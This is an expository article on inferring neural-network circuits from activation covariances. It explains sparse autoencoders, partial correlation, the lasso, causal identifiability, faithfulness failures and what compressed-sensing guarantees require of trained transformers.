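# Inferring neural network circuits from activation covariances: what sparse-recovery theory guarantees

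## What is being inferred, and from what data?

A neural network is a large numerical function that passes a list of numbers through a series of layers and outputs another list. In a language model, the input encodes a stretch of text and the output is a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training sets the function's constants, called weights. Developers design the training process, but in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out those mechanisms after training.

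One way to infer a neural network's circuits is to use statistical methods that estimate the influences among many variables from how those variables vary together. Statisticians also have theorems about when these estimates are correct. Researchers can collect this kind of data in almost any quantity by running the network on thousands of texts, recording its activations, and computing how they correlate.

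### Activations and the residual stream

An activation is the number that one component of a network outputs on one input. Activations change from input to input, unlike weights, which stay fixed once training ends. The data is a table with *n* rows and *p* columns, made by running a model on *n* texts and recording *p* activations for each. Apart from rounding in the hardware, the same text always produces the same activations, so all the variation between rows comes from the choice of texts. A different collection of texts therefore gives different correlations.

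Most current language models are transformers. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information from one position in the text to another, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the numbers at each position separately and contain the units that researchers call neurons. At every position the model also carries a running vector, the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the stream as simply the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. After layer *L*,

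h(L) = h(0) + [attn(1) + mlp(1)] + … + [attn(L) + mlp(L)]

where h(0) is the embedding, the vector with which the model first represents the token. Each layer takes its input from this sum through a linear projection (apart from a normalisation step), so any layer can directly affect any later one, however far apart they are.

The stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons using it. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by 100 to 1, and they have to communicate through those dimensions with just as many neurons in later layers.

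### SAE features and circuits

Neurons are poor units for describing a mechanism because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of input. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that attention heads, the parallel sub-units of an attention layer, have the same problem. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so each concept occupies a direction spread over many neurons.

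A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that researchers train to find those directions. In the standard form given by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, it takes a vector h of the model's activations and computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc),  ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here z is much longer than h, and σ is a nonlinear function that can set entries to zero. Training pushes the reconstruction ĥ towards h while penalising the sum of the absolute values of the entries of z. As a result, a weighted combination of a few columns of W_dec reconstructs any given h. The columns of W_dec are the SAE features, and the entries of z are their activations. Many features match something a person can name, such as a grammatical construction or a topic.

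*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a cross-layer transcoder, a close relative of the SAE that rebuilds the outputs of the MLP layers from sparse features. The largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error was still 21.7%, so the features did not capture a fair part of what the MLPs computed.

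A circuit is a small subgraph of a model's computation that accounts for one behaviour. Its nodes are components or features, and its edges carry information between them. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes a circuit that closes Python strings with the same type of quote mark, single or double, that opened them. It uses two neurons in the earliest MLP layer. One is active for either kind of quote, and the other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single quote. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal to locate the opening quote and copies the second neuron's signal to where the string must close. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

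To check circuits like this one, Gao and colleagues froze every node outside the circuit at its average activation, and the model still did the task. When they removed only the circuit's few nodes, performance collapsed. However, they had trained the model with the great majority of its weights forced to zero, leaving about one in a thousand in the sparsest versions. In an ordinary model with equal predictive skill, the smallest circuits they could find for the same tasks were roughly 16 times larger.

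### Three graphs over one model

Three different graphs now share much the same set of nodes, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The weight graph joins two components if a non-zero weight connects them. Anyone with the model file can construct this graph exactly. It is the same for every input and, in an ordinary transformer, it is dense because almost all the weights are non-zero.

The circuit is specific to a task. Its edges run from earlier components to later ones and are unknown in advance. Researchers hope that it is sparse. In the quote-closing example, the two neurons and two attention channels at the circuit's centre have 41 edges connecting them to the rest of the network, but the circuit uses only 9.

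The conditional-dependence graph has an undirected edge between two recorded variables if they are statistically dependent given all the other recorded variables. The graph describes the joint distribution of the activations, so it depends on the texts as well as the model, and adding or removing a recorded variable can change the edges among the others.

Covariances provide direct evidence only about the conditional-dependence graph. A large body of statistical theory covers estimating that graph from a sample, but its theorems do not justify inferring the circuit from the graph, which is a separate step.

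### Why not read the weights?

It seems unreasonable to estimate a language model's connections when researchers can look them up. Neuroscientists who infer connections from correlated firing usually have no wiring diagram to consult.

The edge between two SAE features has to be computed, because no single weight stores it. The computation multiplies the direction in which the earlier feature adds to the residual stream by the direction in which the later feature reads from it. Elhage and colleagues introduced such products between layers and called them virtual weights. Because millions of features share one stream, practically every pair of features has a virtual weight. Ameisen and colleagues found that this weight can be large even when the two features are never active together. They call this interference.

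*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a note by Anthropic researchers, measures the severity of the problem in a one-layer transformer. The model has 2.9 million parameters, but about 331 million virtual weights when it is written out as connections between its tokens, positions, features and outputs. For the token "IN", the largest virtual weight running straight to the output favours the continuation "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Deleting the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the model's loss by only 0.01 nats, equivalent to giving the correct next token about 1% less probability than before. Size did not reveal which weights to delete, since helpful and harmful weights occurred at every magnitude. Ranking them by effectiveness required estimates from running about 537 million tokens of text through the model. The helpful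 virtual weights that remained still outnumbered the original transformer's parameters, which is a concern for methods that rely on sparsity. However, that count covers everything the model does, and a single task may need far fewer.

Reading individual weights works no better in ordinary (dense) models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports an automated search that found readable explanations for up to 20–30% of the high-impact non-zero weights in weight-sparse models and 0–3% in dense ones.

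Some weight-based work already uses activation statistics for this reason. To screen out interference, Ameisen and colleagues multiply the virtual weight between features *i* and *j* by E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ], where aᵢ and aⱼ are the two activations and E is the average over text. The numerator is a covariance without the means subtracted. For a feature that promotes the names of games, ranking the connections this way brought many more sensible ones to the top. It also moved up some connections with extremely small virtual weights, which suggests that the co-activation term can outweigh the virtual weight it is meant to correct.

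Another reason to infer edges from recorded activations is to save computation. The direct test of an edge is an intervention, which means setting a component's activation by hand and observing what changes downstream. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) object that this takes one intervention per candidate edge, and two layers with 16,384 features each have about 268 million candidate edges between them. Recording activations takes one forward pass per text, and the regression that follows doesn't need the model. Their method, CircuitLasso, already works this way. This argument is weaker than the one from interference. Gradient-based approximations to intervention avoid testing edges one at a time, and Yin and colleagues estimate that a leading one mainly requires two forward passes and one backward pass per input. The regression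 also requires computation that grows with the square of the number of features.

### Covariance, partial correlation and the lasso

The covariance of two variables is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive when they tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1. The covariance matrix, Σ, contains the covariance of every pair of variables, with each variable's variance on the diagonal.

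Partial correlation is meant to separate direct links from indirect ones, which ordinary correlation does not do. The partial correlation of two variables is the correlation between the residuals left after predicting each by linear regression from all the remaining variables. Every partial correlation can be computed at once from the precision matrix, Θ = Σ⁻¹, which is the inverse of the covariance matrix. The partial correlation of variables *i* and *j* is −Θᵢⱼ / √(ΘᵢᵢΘⱼⱼ), so a zero off the diagonal of the precision matrix means a zero partial correlation. If the data are Gaussian (jointly normal), it also means that the two variables are independent given all the others, so the non-zero entries off the diagonal are exactly the edges of the conditional-dependence graph. For other data, a zero generally rules out only a linear relationship between the residuals.

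A chain of three variables shows the difference. Let *a* have variance 1, let *b* equal *a* plus independent noise of variance 1, and let *c* equal *b* plus further independent noise of variance 1. Then *a* influences *b* and *b* influences *c*, but *a* has no direct link to *c*. The variances of *a*, *b* and *c* are 1, 2 and 3, and the values for each pair are as follows.

| Pair | Covariance | Correlation | Precision entry | Partial correlation |
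|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1 | 0.71 | −1 | 0.50 |
| b and c | 2 | 0.82 | −1 | 0.71 |
| a and c | 1 | 0.58 | 0 | 0 |

The last row can be checked by hand. The best linear prediction of *a* from *b* is b/2, and the best prediction of *c* from *b* is *b* itself. The residuals, a − b/2 and c − b, have covariance 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. Drawing an edge for every sizeable correlation would join *a* to *c* and produce a triangle. Partial correlations recover the chain, but not the direction of its edges.

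Those figures assume exact covariances. With 1,000 samples, the estimated partial correlation of *a* and *c* would usually be within 0.06 of zero but almost never exactly zero. When there are at least as many variables as samples, as can easily happen with SAE features, the sample covariance matrix has no inverse, so the shortcut cannot be used.

The lasso deals with both difficulties by assuming that most of the true links are absent. It is linear regression with a penalty: to predict *y* from x₁, …, xₚ, choose the coefficients β that minimise

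½ × (mean squared error) + λ × (|β₁| + … + |βₚ|)

The larger λ is, the more coefficients the lasso sets to exactly zero. The lasso applies to graphs because, in an ordinary regression of variable *i* on all the others, the coefficient of variable *j* is −Θᵢⱼ / Θᵢᵢ, which is zero exactly when the precision matrix entry Θᵢⱼ is zero. In the chain, ordinary regression of *c* on *a* and *b* gives coefficients 0 and 1. The lasso with λ = 0.2 gives 0 and 0.9, so it selects the right variable, but the penalty shrinks its coefficient. A related method, the graphical lasso, estimates the whole precision matrix at once by maximum likelihood, with the same kind of penalty on its entries.

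### The question

Theorems guarantee recovery for the lasso, the graphical lasso and compressed sensing, which reconstructs a sparse signal from fewer measurements than it has unknowns. Broadly, these methods find exactly the right non-zero entries if the hidden structure is sparse enough, the variables are not too strongly related to one another and the sample is large enough. Statisticians proved the theorems with noisy measurements and random variables in mind. Do their conditions hold when the data are covariances between the activations of a trained transformer, and the hidden structure is the circuit behind one of its behaviours? If a condition fails, is the estimated graph still a usable approximation to the circuit, or does it look precise while describing something else?

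## What does a covariance matrix determine when data are unlimited?

Even if a researcher ran a model on infinitely many texts and knew the covariance matrix Σ exactly, several different graphs might still produce the same Σ. A structure is identifiable when only one graph can produce Σ. If covariances do not identify a circuit, recording more activations will not help, so the question of identifiability comes before any question of sample size.

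### The linear structural model

Most of the theory starts from the linear structural equation model. Each variable is a weighted sum of the variables that directly influence it, called its parents, plus a noise term of its own:

x = B′x + e

Here x is the vector of all *p* variables, B′ is the transpose of B, and the entry Bⱼₖ is the weight of the edge from variable *j* to variable *k*, or zero if there is no edge. The noise terms in e are independent, and the diagonal matrix W has their variances σ₁², …, σₚ² on its diagonal. The graph has no cycles, so the variables can be ordered so that every edge goes from an earlier variable to a later one.

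The precision matrix follows in a few steps. Moving B′x to the left-hand side gives (I − B)′x = e, where I is the identity matrix. Taking covariances of both sides gives (I − B)′ Σ (I − B) = W, and inverting gives

Θ = Σ⁻¹ = (I − B) W⁻¹ (I − B)′

For two variables with *j* before *k* in the order, multiplying this out gives

Θⱼₖ = −Bⱼₖ / σₖ² + the sum, over every later variable *l*, of Bⱼₗ Bₖₗ / σₗ²

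The first term comes from a direct edge between *j* and *k*. The second is non-zero only if the two variables share a child. Loh and Bühlmann (2013), in *High-dimensional learning of linear causal networks via inverse covariance estimation*, showed that this holds whether or not the noise is Gaussian. Therefore, for almost every choice of weights, the non-zero entries of the precision matrix correspond to the edges of the moralized graph, which is formed by joining every pair of variables that share a child and then removing all the arrowheads.

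### Edges between co-parents

The smallest example has three variables. Let *a* and *b* be independent with variance 1, and let *c* = *a* + *b* + noise of variance 1. The correlation of *a* and *b* is 0. Their entry in the precision matrix is 1 × 1 / 1 = 1, and each has a diagonal entry of 2, so their partial correlation is −1/√(2 × 2) = −0.5. It is negative because, among cases with the same value of *c*, a high *a* tends to go with a low *b*. The conditional-dependence graph is therefore a triangle, although neither *a* nor *b* influences the other.

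The number of these extra edges grows with the square of the number of parents. In the language model GPT-2 small, each MLP neuron takes input from all 768 dimensions of the residual stream, so it has 768 × 767 / 2 = 294,528 pairs of parents. A directed graph containing only one such neuron and its incoming edges has 768 edges, which connect 0.26% of the possible pairs of nodes, while the corresponding conditional-dependence graph can connect every pair.

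The extra edges between a unit's inputs get stronger as the unit's noise decreases and the inputs explain more of its variance. Suppose the 768 inputs are independent with variance 1, and each has a weight of 1/√768, so that together they contribute a variance of 1 to the unit. The partial correlation between any two inputs is then −w² / (w² + σ²), where *w* is the weight and σ² is the unit's noise variance. With σ² = 1 it is −0.0013, which would take many samples to detect. With σ² = 0.01 it is −0.12. It approaches −1 as the noise disappears. With no noise, the unit is an exact function of its inputs and the covariance matrix has no inverse.

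A sparse circuit therefore does not imply a sparse precision matrix. Loh and Bühlmann note that the moralized graph is generally much larger than the directed graph without its arrowheads. Their method uses the moralized graph only as a first step, to narrow the search for the directed graph.

### Chain, fork and Markov equivalence

Even a correct set of edges has no arrowheads. Two other graphs can reproduce the covariance matrix of the previous section's chain exactly.

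| Graph | Equations | Noise variances of a, b, c |
|---|---|---|
| a → b → c | b = a + noise; c = b + noise | 1, 1, 1 |
| a ← b → c | a = b/2 + noise; c = b + noise | 0.5, 2, 1 |
| a ← b ← c | b = 2c/3 + noise; a = b/2 + noise | 0.5, 0.67, 3 |

(A variable with no parents is all noise, so its noise variance equals its total variance.) Means and covariances fully describe a Gaussian distribution, so if the noise is Gaussian, no amount of data can distinguish these three models, even though they predict different effects from changing *a* by hand.

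Statisticians call such graphs Markov equivalent because they imply the same conditional independences. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (Marx, Gretton and Mooij, 2020) explains that two directed graphs are equivalent if they join the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders. A collider here is a variable with two parents that have no edge between them, like *c* in the co-parent example. Covariances distinguish colliders from chains and forks because the two ends of a collider are uncorrelated until one adjusts for the middle variable, whereas the ends of a chain or fork are correlated until one does.

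A graph that joins every pair of variables has no colliders of this kind, so all *p*! orderings are equivalent. A more sophisticated analysis of the covariances would not help either. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Versatile Causal Discovery Framework to Allow Causally-Related Hidden Variables* that, without hidden causes, the ranks of blocks of the covariance matrix carry no more information about the graph than conditional independences do.

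The situation is slightly worse than the table suggests because, as Loh and Bühlmann note, any Gaussian distribution fits a linear model in any order of the variables. The chain's data also fit the order *a*, *c*, *b*, with edges between all three pairs. To reject that model, one has to assume faithfulness, meaning that every independence in the data comes from the graph. In the data, *a* and *c* are independent given *b*, and a graph joining all three variables would produce that independence only by coincidence.

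### Equal noise variances

With extra assumptions, the covariance matrix can determine which way the arrows point. Peters and Bühlmann (2012) proved in *Identifiability of Gaussian structural equation models with equal error variances* that a linear Gaussian model is fully identifiable if all its noise terms have the same variance. In the table, only the chain meets this condition.

This works because the product of the noise variances equals the determinant of Σ, which is 1 in every row of the table. Positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are all equal. The true graph, the chain, therefore has the smallest total prediction error, at 3, compared with 3.5 for the fork and 4.17 for the reversed chain. Loh and Bühlmann proved that no other model ties with the true one. They also extended the result to non-Gaussian noise and to unequal variances that are known up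 to a common factor. *Identifiability of Gaussian Structural Equation Models with Homogeneous and Heterogeneous Error Variances* (2019) gives conditions that cover some models with unknown, unequal variances.

The assumption of equal noise variances is weak because it depends on units. Multiplying one variable by ten multiplies its noise variance by a hundred. Loh and Bühlmann give a two-variable case in which x₁ has variance 1 and x₂ = −x₁/2 plus noise of variance 1/4. The total error is 1.25 in the true direction and 1 in the reverse, so the method picks the wrong direction. Moderate departures from equality did less harm in Peters and Bühlmann's simulations with 10 variables. Even when they drew the noise variances from between 0.1 and 1.9, their method did no worse than a standard one that recovers only the equivalence class. For SAE features, though, the scale of an activation depends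 partly on how the developers normalised the dictionary, and nothing in transformer training pushes the unexplained variances towards equality.

### How variance gives away the order in simulated benchmarks

This dependence on scale has also made some algorithms look better than they are. Researchers usually test methods for finding directed graphs on simulated data, because they seldom know the true graph behind real data. In a typical simulation, noise accumulates from parents to children, so variance grows along the order of influence, as it does in the chain, where the variances are 1, 2 and 3.

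Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, measured the fraction of directed paths that run from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one. It averaged above 0.94 in their simulations, which used common settings, but was only 0.57 in a real protein-signalling data set, where 0.5 is chance. They also tested a deliberately naive algorithm that sorts the variables by variance and runs a lasso regression of each on those before it. In the simulations, it matched two prominent algorithms, NOTEARS and GOLEM. When they rescaled every variable to variance 1, the naive algorithm did no better than random ordering, and NOTEARS and GOLEM no longer recovered the true graph or even its equivalence class.

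Some clues to the order remain after the finished data are rescaled. In the chain, the correlation between neighbours rises from 0.71 to 0.82 along the order, and rescaling does not change correlations. *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order* (2023) describes a related pattern in the fraction of each variable's variance that the other variables explain. Sorting the variables by that fraction recovers the structure of common simulations equally well from raw and rescaled data.

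Ormaniec, Sussex and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing Structural Causal Models*, proposed rescaling each variable during simulation, before it feeds into its children. Herman, Wahl and colleagues (2025), in *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation*, found that this produces the opposite pattern in dense graphs, though they argue that real data should show a mild version of it. There is still no agreed benchmark, and a high score on simulated graphs is weak evidence that a method would find the direction of edges between activations.

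### Non-Gaussian noise

Another way to recover direction is to use more than covariances. Suppose *a* is a coin flip worth +1 or −1, and *b* is the sum of *a* and a second, independent flip. Predicting *b* from *a* leaves the second flip as the residual, which is independent of *a*. In the reverse direction, the best linear prediction of *a* is b/2, and the residual is uncorrelated with *b* but not independent of it. The residual is always 0 when *b* is 2 or −2, and always 1 or −1 when *b* is 0. The true direction is therefore the one that leaves an independent residual. If the coin flips were replaced with Gaussian variables, the residual would be independent in both directions, and this test could not identify the true one.

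Peters and Bühlmann credit Shimizu and colleagues (2006) with the general result that linear models with independent non-Gaussian noise are identifiable. The original method used independent component analysis, which separates mixed signals into independent sources.

SAE features are zero on most tokens, so their distributions are far from Gaussian and in principle suit this approach. However, the approach needs the activations themselves, because a covariance matrix does not show how a distribution departs from Gaussian. It also needs noise terms that are independent across variables. In a transformer, the input text determines every activation, so the "noise" is only the part of each activation that the linear equations do not explain. Yin and colleagues call this linearization error, and it is one reason they do not rely on identifiability theorems for CircuitLasso.

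### Cancelling paths

Faithfulness can also fail, and then the statistics don't show some real influences. Suppose *a* influences *c* directly with weight *w*, and also through *b* with weights *u* and *v*. If *a* has variance 1, its covariance with *c* is w + uv. When w = −uv, the two paths cancel, and *a* and *c* are uncorrelated.

Marx and colleagues describe an old example from medicine. Birth-control pills may raise the risk of thrombosis directly, but they also prevent pregnancy, which itself raises that risk. If the two effects cancelled out, the pill and thrombosis would look unrelated. The three variables would then show the same independences as a collider, in which the pill and thrombosis both affect pregnancy, so data of this kind could not show that the collider is wrong.

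Peters and Bühlmann simulated such a case, with *b* = −*a* + noise and *c* = *a* + *b* + noise, drawing 500 samples in each of 100 runs. In all 100 runs, two standard algorithms that assume faithfulness returned the same wrong graph, with *a* and *c* as separate causes of *b*, while the equal-variance method found the right graph.

Contributions to a precision entry can also cancel. Suppose all three weights are +1 and all noise has unit variance. The direct edge from *a* to *b* contributes −1 to their precision entry and their shared child *c* contributes +1, so the entry is 0. Given the exact covariance matrix and a penalty approaching zero, the graphical lasso would then omit the edge from *a* to *b*, although their correlation is 0.71.

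With finite data, an algorithm cannot distinguish a tiny partial correlation from zero, so near-cancellations matter as well as exact ones. The usual defence of faithfulness covers only exact cancellation, which has probability zero if the weights come from a continuous distribution. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, showed that near-cancellations can be common even in small graphs. They simulated random graphs with 10 variables and an average of two neighbours each, drawing the weights uniformly between −1 and 1. In about 90% of the graphs, at least one partial correlation that should have been non-zero was smaller than 0.01. In about 70%, one was smaller than 0.001, which is roughly the sampling error with a million samples.

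Uhler and colleagues also proved lower bounds for particular shapes of graph. For 10 variables and a threshold of 0.01, their formulas give these bounds.

| Shape of the graph | Minimum share of models below the threshold |
|---|---|
| Tree | 9% |
| Single loop (ignoring arrowheads) | 37% |
| One source, eight parallel intermediates, one target | more than 99.9% |

In a tree, only one path joins any two variables, so paths cannot cancel. The failures come from weights close to zero, and excluding small weights removes many of these failures. In the third shape, many parallel paths can offset one another even when every weight is large, so excluding small weights made hardly any difference. These figures count every possible set of variables to adjust for. An algorithm that tests fewer sets has fewer chances to fail, although this helped only slightly in the simulations of general graphs.

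The third shape is the one that resembles a transformer, where many heads and neurons read from the same stream and write back to it. Training also chooses the weights jointly, so the argument from independent random draws does not apply. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gives direct evidence of near-cancellation in a language model. It examines important components missed by a fast gradient-based estimate of how much each component affects the output. In Pythia-12B, which has 12 billion parameters, two of the worst misses had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, so indirect paths had cancelled most of the direct effect. These are effects of interventions on the output, not correlations between activations, but both depend on the same sum over paths.

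### What a known order adds

Suppose now that the order of the variables is known. The equation for variable *k* contains only earlier variables, and its noise is uncorrelated with all of them. Write S for the covariance matrix of the earlier variables, s for the vector of their covariances with variable *k*, and β for the weights of the edges into *k*. Multiplying the equation by each earlier variable and averaging gives

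S β = s,  so  β = S⁻¹ s

That is the ordinary regression of variable *k* on its predecessors. If S is invertible, the only solution is column *k* of B. Repeating this for every variable recovers the whole directed graph and its weights from the covariance matrix alone. The noise need not be Gaussian or have equal variances, and rescaling the variables only rescales the weights.

Knowing the order also removes the problems of co-parents and cancellation. In the co-parent example, regressing *b* on *a* gives the correct coefficient of 0, but adding *c* to the regression would change it to −0.5. In Peters and Bühlmann's cancelling example, regressing *c* on *a* and *b* gives the correct weights of 1 and 1, even though *a* and *c* are uncorrelated. Uhler and colleagues note that in their three-variable case, once the order is known, each edge can be checked with a standard test of whether a single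 weight is zero, and the difficulties with faithfulness do not arise.

Loh and Bühlmann thought it unrealistic to know the order in practice, except in special cases. A transformer is one such case because earlier layers feed later ones, attention usually comes before the MLP within a layer, and units in the same MLP layer do not feed one another. The regression therefore needs only the order between layers. CircuitLasso fixes at zero every weight that would run backwards or within a block. Because the order is known, regression on earlier layers is a much better starting point for circuits than the graphical lasso, which doesn't use the order and estimates the moralized graph.

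The result depends on including all the predecessors. In the chain, regressing *c* on *a* alone gives a weight of 1 for an edge that does not exist. For SAE features, Yin and colleagues fit a separate regression for each pair of locations in the model. This is reasonable between consecutive points on the residual stream, because everything from earlier layers at that position has to pass through the stream. Between distant layers, however, the coefficients mix direct and indirect effects. Attention also brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and any unrecorded activations at those positions act as hidden causes.

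The matrix S must also have an inverse. In the linear model, it does whenever every variable has some noise of its own. Yang, Ghassami and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations*, find that almost all earlier work assumes such noise. The assumption fails when some activations are exact functions of others. With finite data, S also has no inverse when there are fewer texts than possible parents, and a feature downstream of two 16,384-feature dictionaries has 32,768 possible parents. Determining the weights then requires assuming sparsity.

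## What does compressed sensing guarantee, and what does it require?

Compressed sensing is the theory of when assuming sparsity is enough to identify the true solution. Mathematicians developed it in the mid-2000s for problems such as medical imaging, where a scanner may take far fewer measurements than the image has pixels.

The unknown is a vector z with *p* entries, of which only *s* are non-zero. Nobody knows in advance which ones. The data are *n* measurements,

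y = Az

where A is a matrix with *n* rows and *p* columns, and *n* is much smaller than *p*. Each measurement is a weighted sum of the entries of z, with the weights in the corresponding row of A.

### Basis pursuit

The obvious method is to try every possible set of *s* entries and keep one that fits. This is hopeless at the scale of a language model, since there are about 10⁴⁵⁷ ways to choose 134 entries from 131,072. Basis pursuit replaces the search with a single optimisation:

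minimise |z₁| + … + |zₚ| subject to Az = y

Computers can solve this efficiently as a linear program. The sum is the same as the lasso's penalty, but here the fit must be exact.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example that stores three colours in two dimensions. Red is (1, 0), green is (−1/2, √3/2) and blue is (−1/2, −√3/2). These directions sum to zero, so adding the same amount of all three colours leaves y unchanged. A dark red with coefficients (1/3, 0, 0) therefore has the same y as a salmon with (1, 2/3, 2/3). The absolute coefficients sum to 1/3 for the dark red and 7/3 for the salmon. No other solution has a sum as low as 1/3, so basis pursuit correctly returns the dark red.

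Basis pursuit can fail with two colours. Red plus green gives the same y as −1 times blue, but the absolute coefficients sum to 2 for red plus green and only 1 for −1 times blue, so basis pursuit returns −1 times blue. Forbidding negative coefficients would fix this case. SAE activations are normally non-negative, but the standard theorems allow coefficients of either sign.

### Coherence and restricted isometry

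The simplest guarantee depends on the coherence of A, written μ. This is the largest absolute inner product between any two different columns, after scaling every column to length 1. Basis pursuit recovers every z with *s* non-zero entries if

s < (1 + 1/μ) / 2

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, write the same condition as μ < 1/(2s − 1) and attribute it to Donoho and Elad and to Tropp. In the colour example μ is 1/2, so s must be less than 1.5. The guarantee therefore covers one colour but not two, and basis pursuit did fail with two.

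Coherence cannot be very small when there are many more columns than rows. The Welch bound, which Ivanitskiy and colleagues also use, is

μ ≥ √( (p − n) / (n(p − 1)) )

For large *p* this is close to 1/√n, so the coherence guarantee can never cover many more than √n/2 non-zero entries. It is pessimistic because it depends only on the largest overlap between any two columns and must hold even if all the overlaps add up in the same direction.

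Candes, Romberg and Tao (2005), in *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements*, used a condition on larger sets of columns. The restricted isometry constant δₛ is the smallest number for which

(1 − δₛ) ‖c‖² ≤ ‖A_T c‖² ≤ (1 + δₛ) ‖c‖²

for every set T of at most *s* columns and every vector of coefficients c, where A_T contains only the columns in T. A small δₛ means that every such set is nearly orthogonal. Basis pursuit recovers every *s*-sparse vector exactly if δₛ + δ₂ₛ + δ₃ₛ < 1. Sets larger than *s* matter because the difference between two *s*-sparse vectors can have 2*s* non-zero entries. If A could shrink such a difference to zero, both vectors would give the same measurements.

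Checking this condition directly for a large matrix would mean testing an astronomical number of sets. Its great advantage is that random matrices satisfy it with overwhelming probability. If the entries of A are independent Gaussian variables, the number of measurements needed is only of the order of

s log(p/s)

The expression *s* log(*p*/*s*) grows almost in proportion to *s*, whereas the coherence guarantee requires *n* to grow with *s*². The expression is roughly the logarithm of the number of possible sets of *s* entries, and it leaves out a constant multiplier. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) uses it without a multiplier as the threshold for Gaussian matrices, while noting that the exact constant is not known in general.

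Recovery also tolerates noise. If the measurements are y = Az + e and the error e has length at most ε, a version of basis pursuit that allows a misfit of ε recovers z to within Cε. Candes and colleagues calculate that C is about 8.82 when δ₄ₛ = 1/5. They prove a similar result for vectors with a few large entries and many small ones.

### Where the matrix comes from

These theorems assume that the experimenter knows A. In the best-known results, the experimenter also chooses A, usually at random. *Compressed Sensing* (Donoho, 2006) describes the method as designing a way to acquire data. The experimenter fixes the measurements in advance, for instance by drawing each column of A at random from the unit sphere, and so can make them unrelated to the signal.

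*Robust Uncertainty Principles* (Candes, Romberg and Tao, 2004) gives an example in which a sparse signal can't be recovered because of which frequencies were measured. The signal has 10,000 points and is zero except for 100 evenly spaced spikes of equal height. Its Fourier transform, which breaks the signal into frequencies, is also zero except at 100 evenly spaced frequencies. If only the other 9,900 frequencies are measured, every measurement is zero. No algorithm could then distinguish the signal from one that is zero everywhere, even though the measurements cover 99% of the frequencies. This is very unlikely to happen when the frequencies are chosen at random, which is the case the paper's main theorem covers.

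In a neural network, the equation y = Az can describe three different tasks.

| Task | y | A | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the features at one token | The activation vector | A known SAE dictionary | Feature activations |
| Learn the dictionary | Activation vectors at many tokens | Unknown | Unknown |
| Find one unit's inputs | The unit's activation on each text | Upstream activations, one row per text | Connection weights |

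Nobody designs A in any of these tasks. Training produces the dictionary, and the model and the choice of texts determine the upstream activations.

### Reading features with a known dictionary

The first task treats superposition as compressed sensing. The unknown is the vector of feature activations, which is sparse because only a few features are active. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) formalizes this correspondence. The number of measurements, *n*, is the width of the layer. Running more texts does not help, because each token is a separate problem with the same *n*.

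Consider an SAE with 131,072 features for Google's Gemma 2 27B, whose residual stream has 4,608 dimensions. About 134 features are active on an average token. The Welch bound gives

μ ≥ √( 126,464 / (4,608 × 131,071) ) ≈ 0.0145

Therefore 1/μ is at most 69.1, and even with an ideal dictionary of this size, the coherence guarantee would cover at most 35 active features, while the actual number is 134. A version for noisy measurements, which Candes and colleagues quote from earlier work, divides by 4 instead of 2 and covers only 17.

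The scaling for random matrices is much more encouraging. With natural logarithms, s log(p/s) is 134 × log(978), or about 920. The model has five times that many dimensions, so the guarantee would hold if the constant factor omitted from the scaling were below 5. Constants in proofs can be much larger. The explicit constant in the 2004 theorem on random frequencies would require at least 47,000 measurements here. In that paper's simulations, which used much shorter signals, eight measurements per non-zero entry were enough for recovery more than 90% of the time, and Gemma's residual stream provides 34 per active feature.

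A trained dictionary, however, is not a random matrix. Suppose two of its features have a cosine similarity of 0.7. The coherence limit falls to 1.2, so the guarantee covers only a single active feature. The restricted isometry condition also fails, because δ₂ is at least 0.7 and the sum in the condition exceeds 1 even for *s* = 1. Recovery may still succeed on most tokens, since many will activate neither feature, but the theorems no longer guarantee it for every token.

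Reconstruction error weakens the guarantee further. A typical SAE for GPT-2 leaves about 11% of the variance of the activations unexplained, so the error is about a third of the length of an average activation vector, measured from the mean. Multiplying this error by 8.82 gives a bound of nearly three times the vector's length, which is larger than the error from guessing that every feature is zero. The SAE would need to explain almost 99% of the variance for the bound to be useful.

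### One linear step is weaker than basis pursuit

A standard SAE encoder applies one linear map and then sets small values to zero, rather than running basis pursuit. Garg and colleagues proved that any linear readout that works for every combination of *s* active features needs a width of at least order s² log(p/s) / log s. For the Gemma example, this expression is about 25,000, again without its constant. Adding a bias and an activation function to the readout barely helps.

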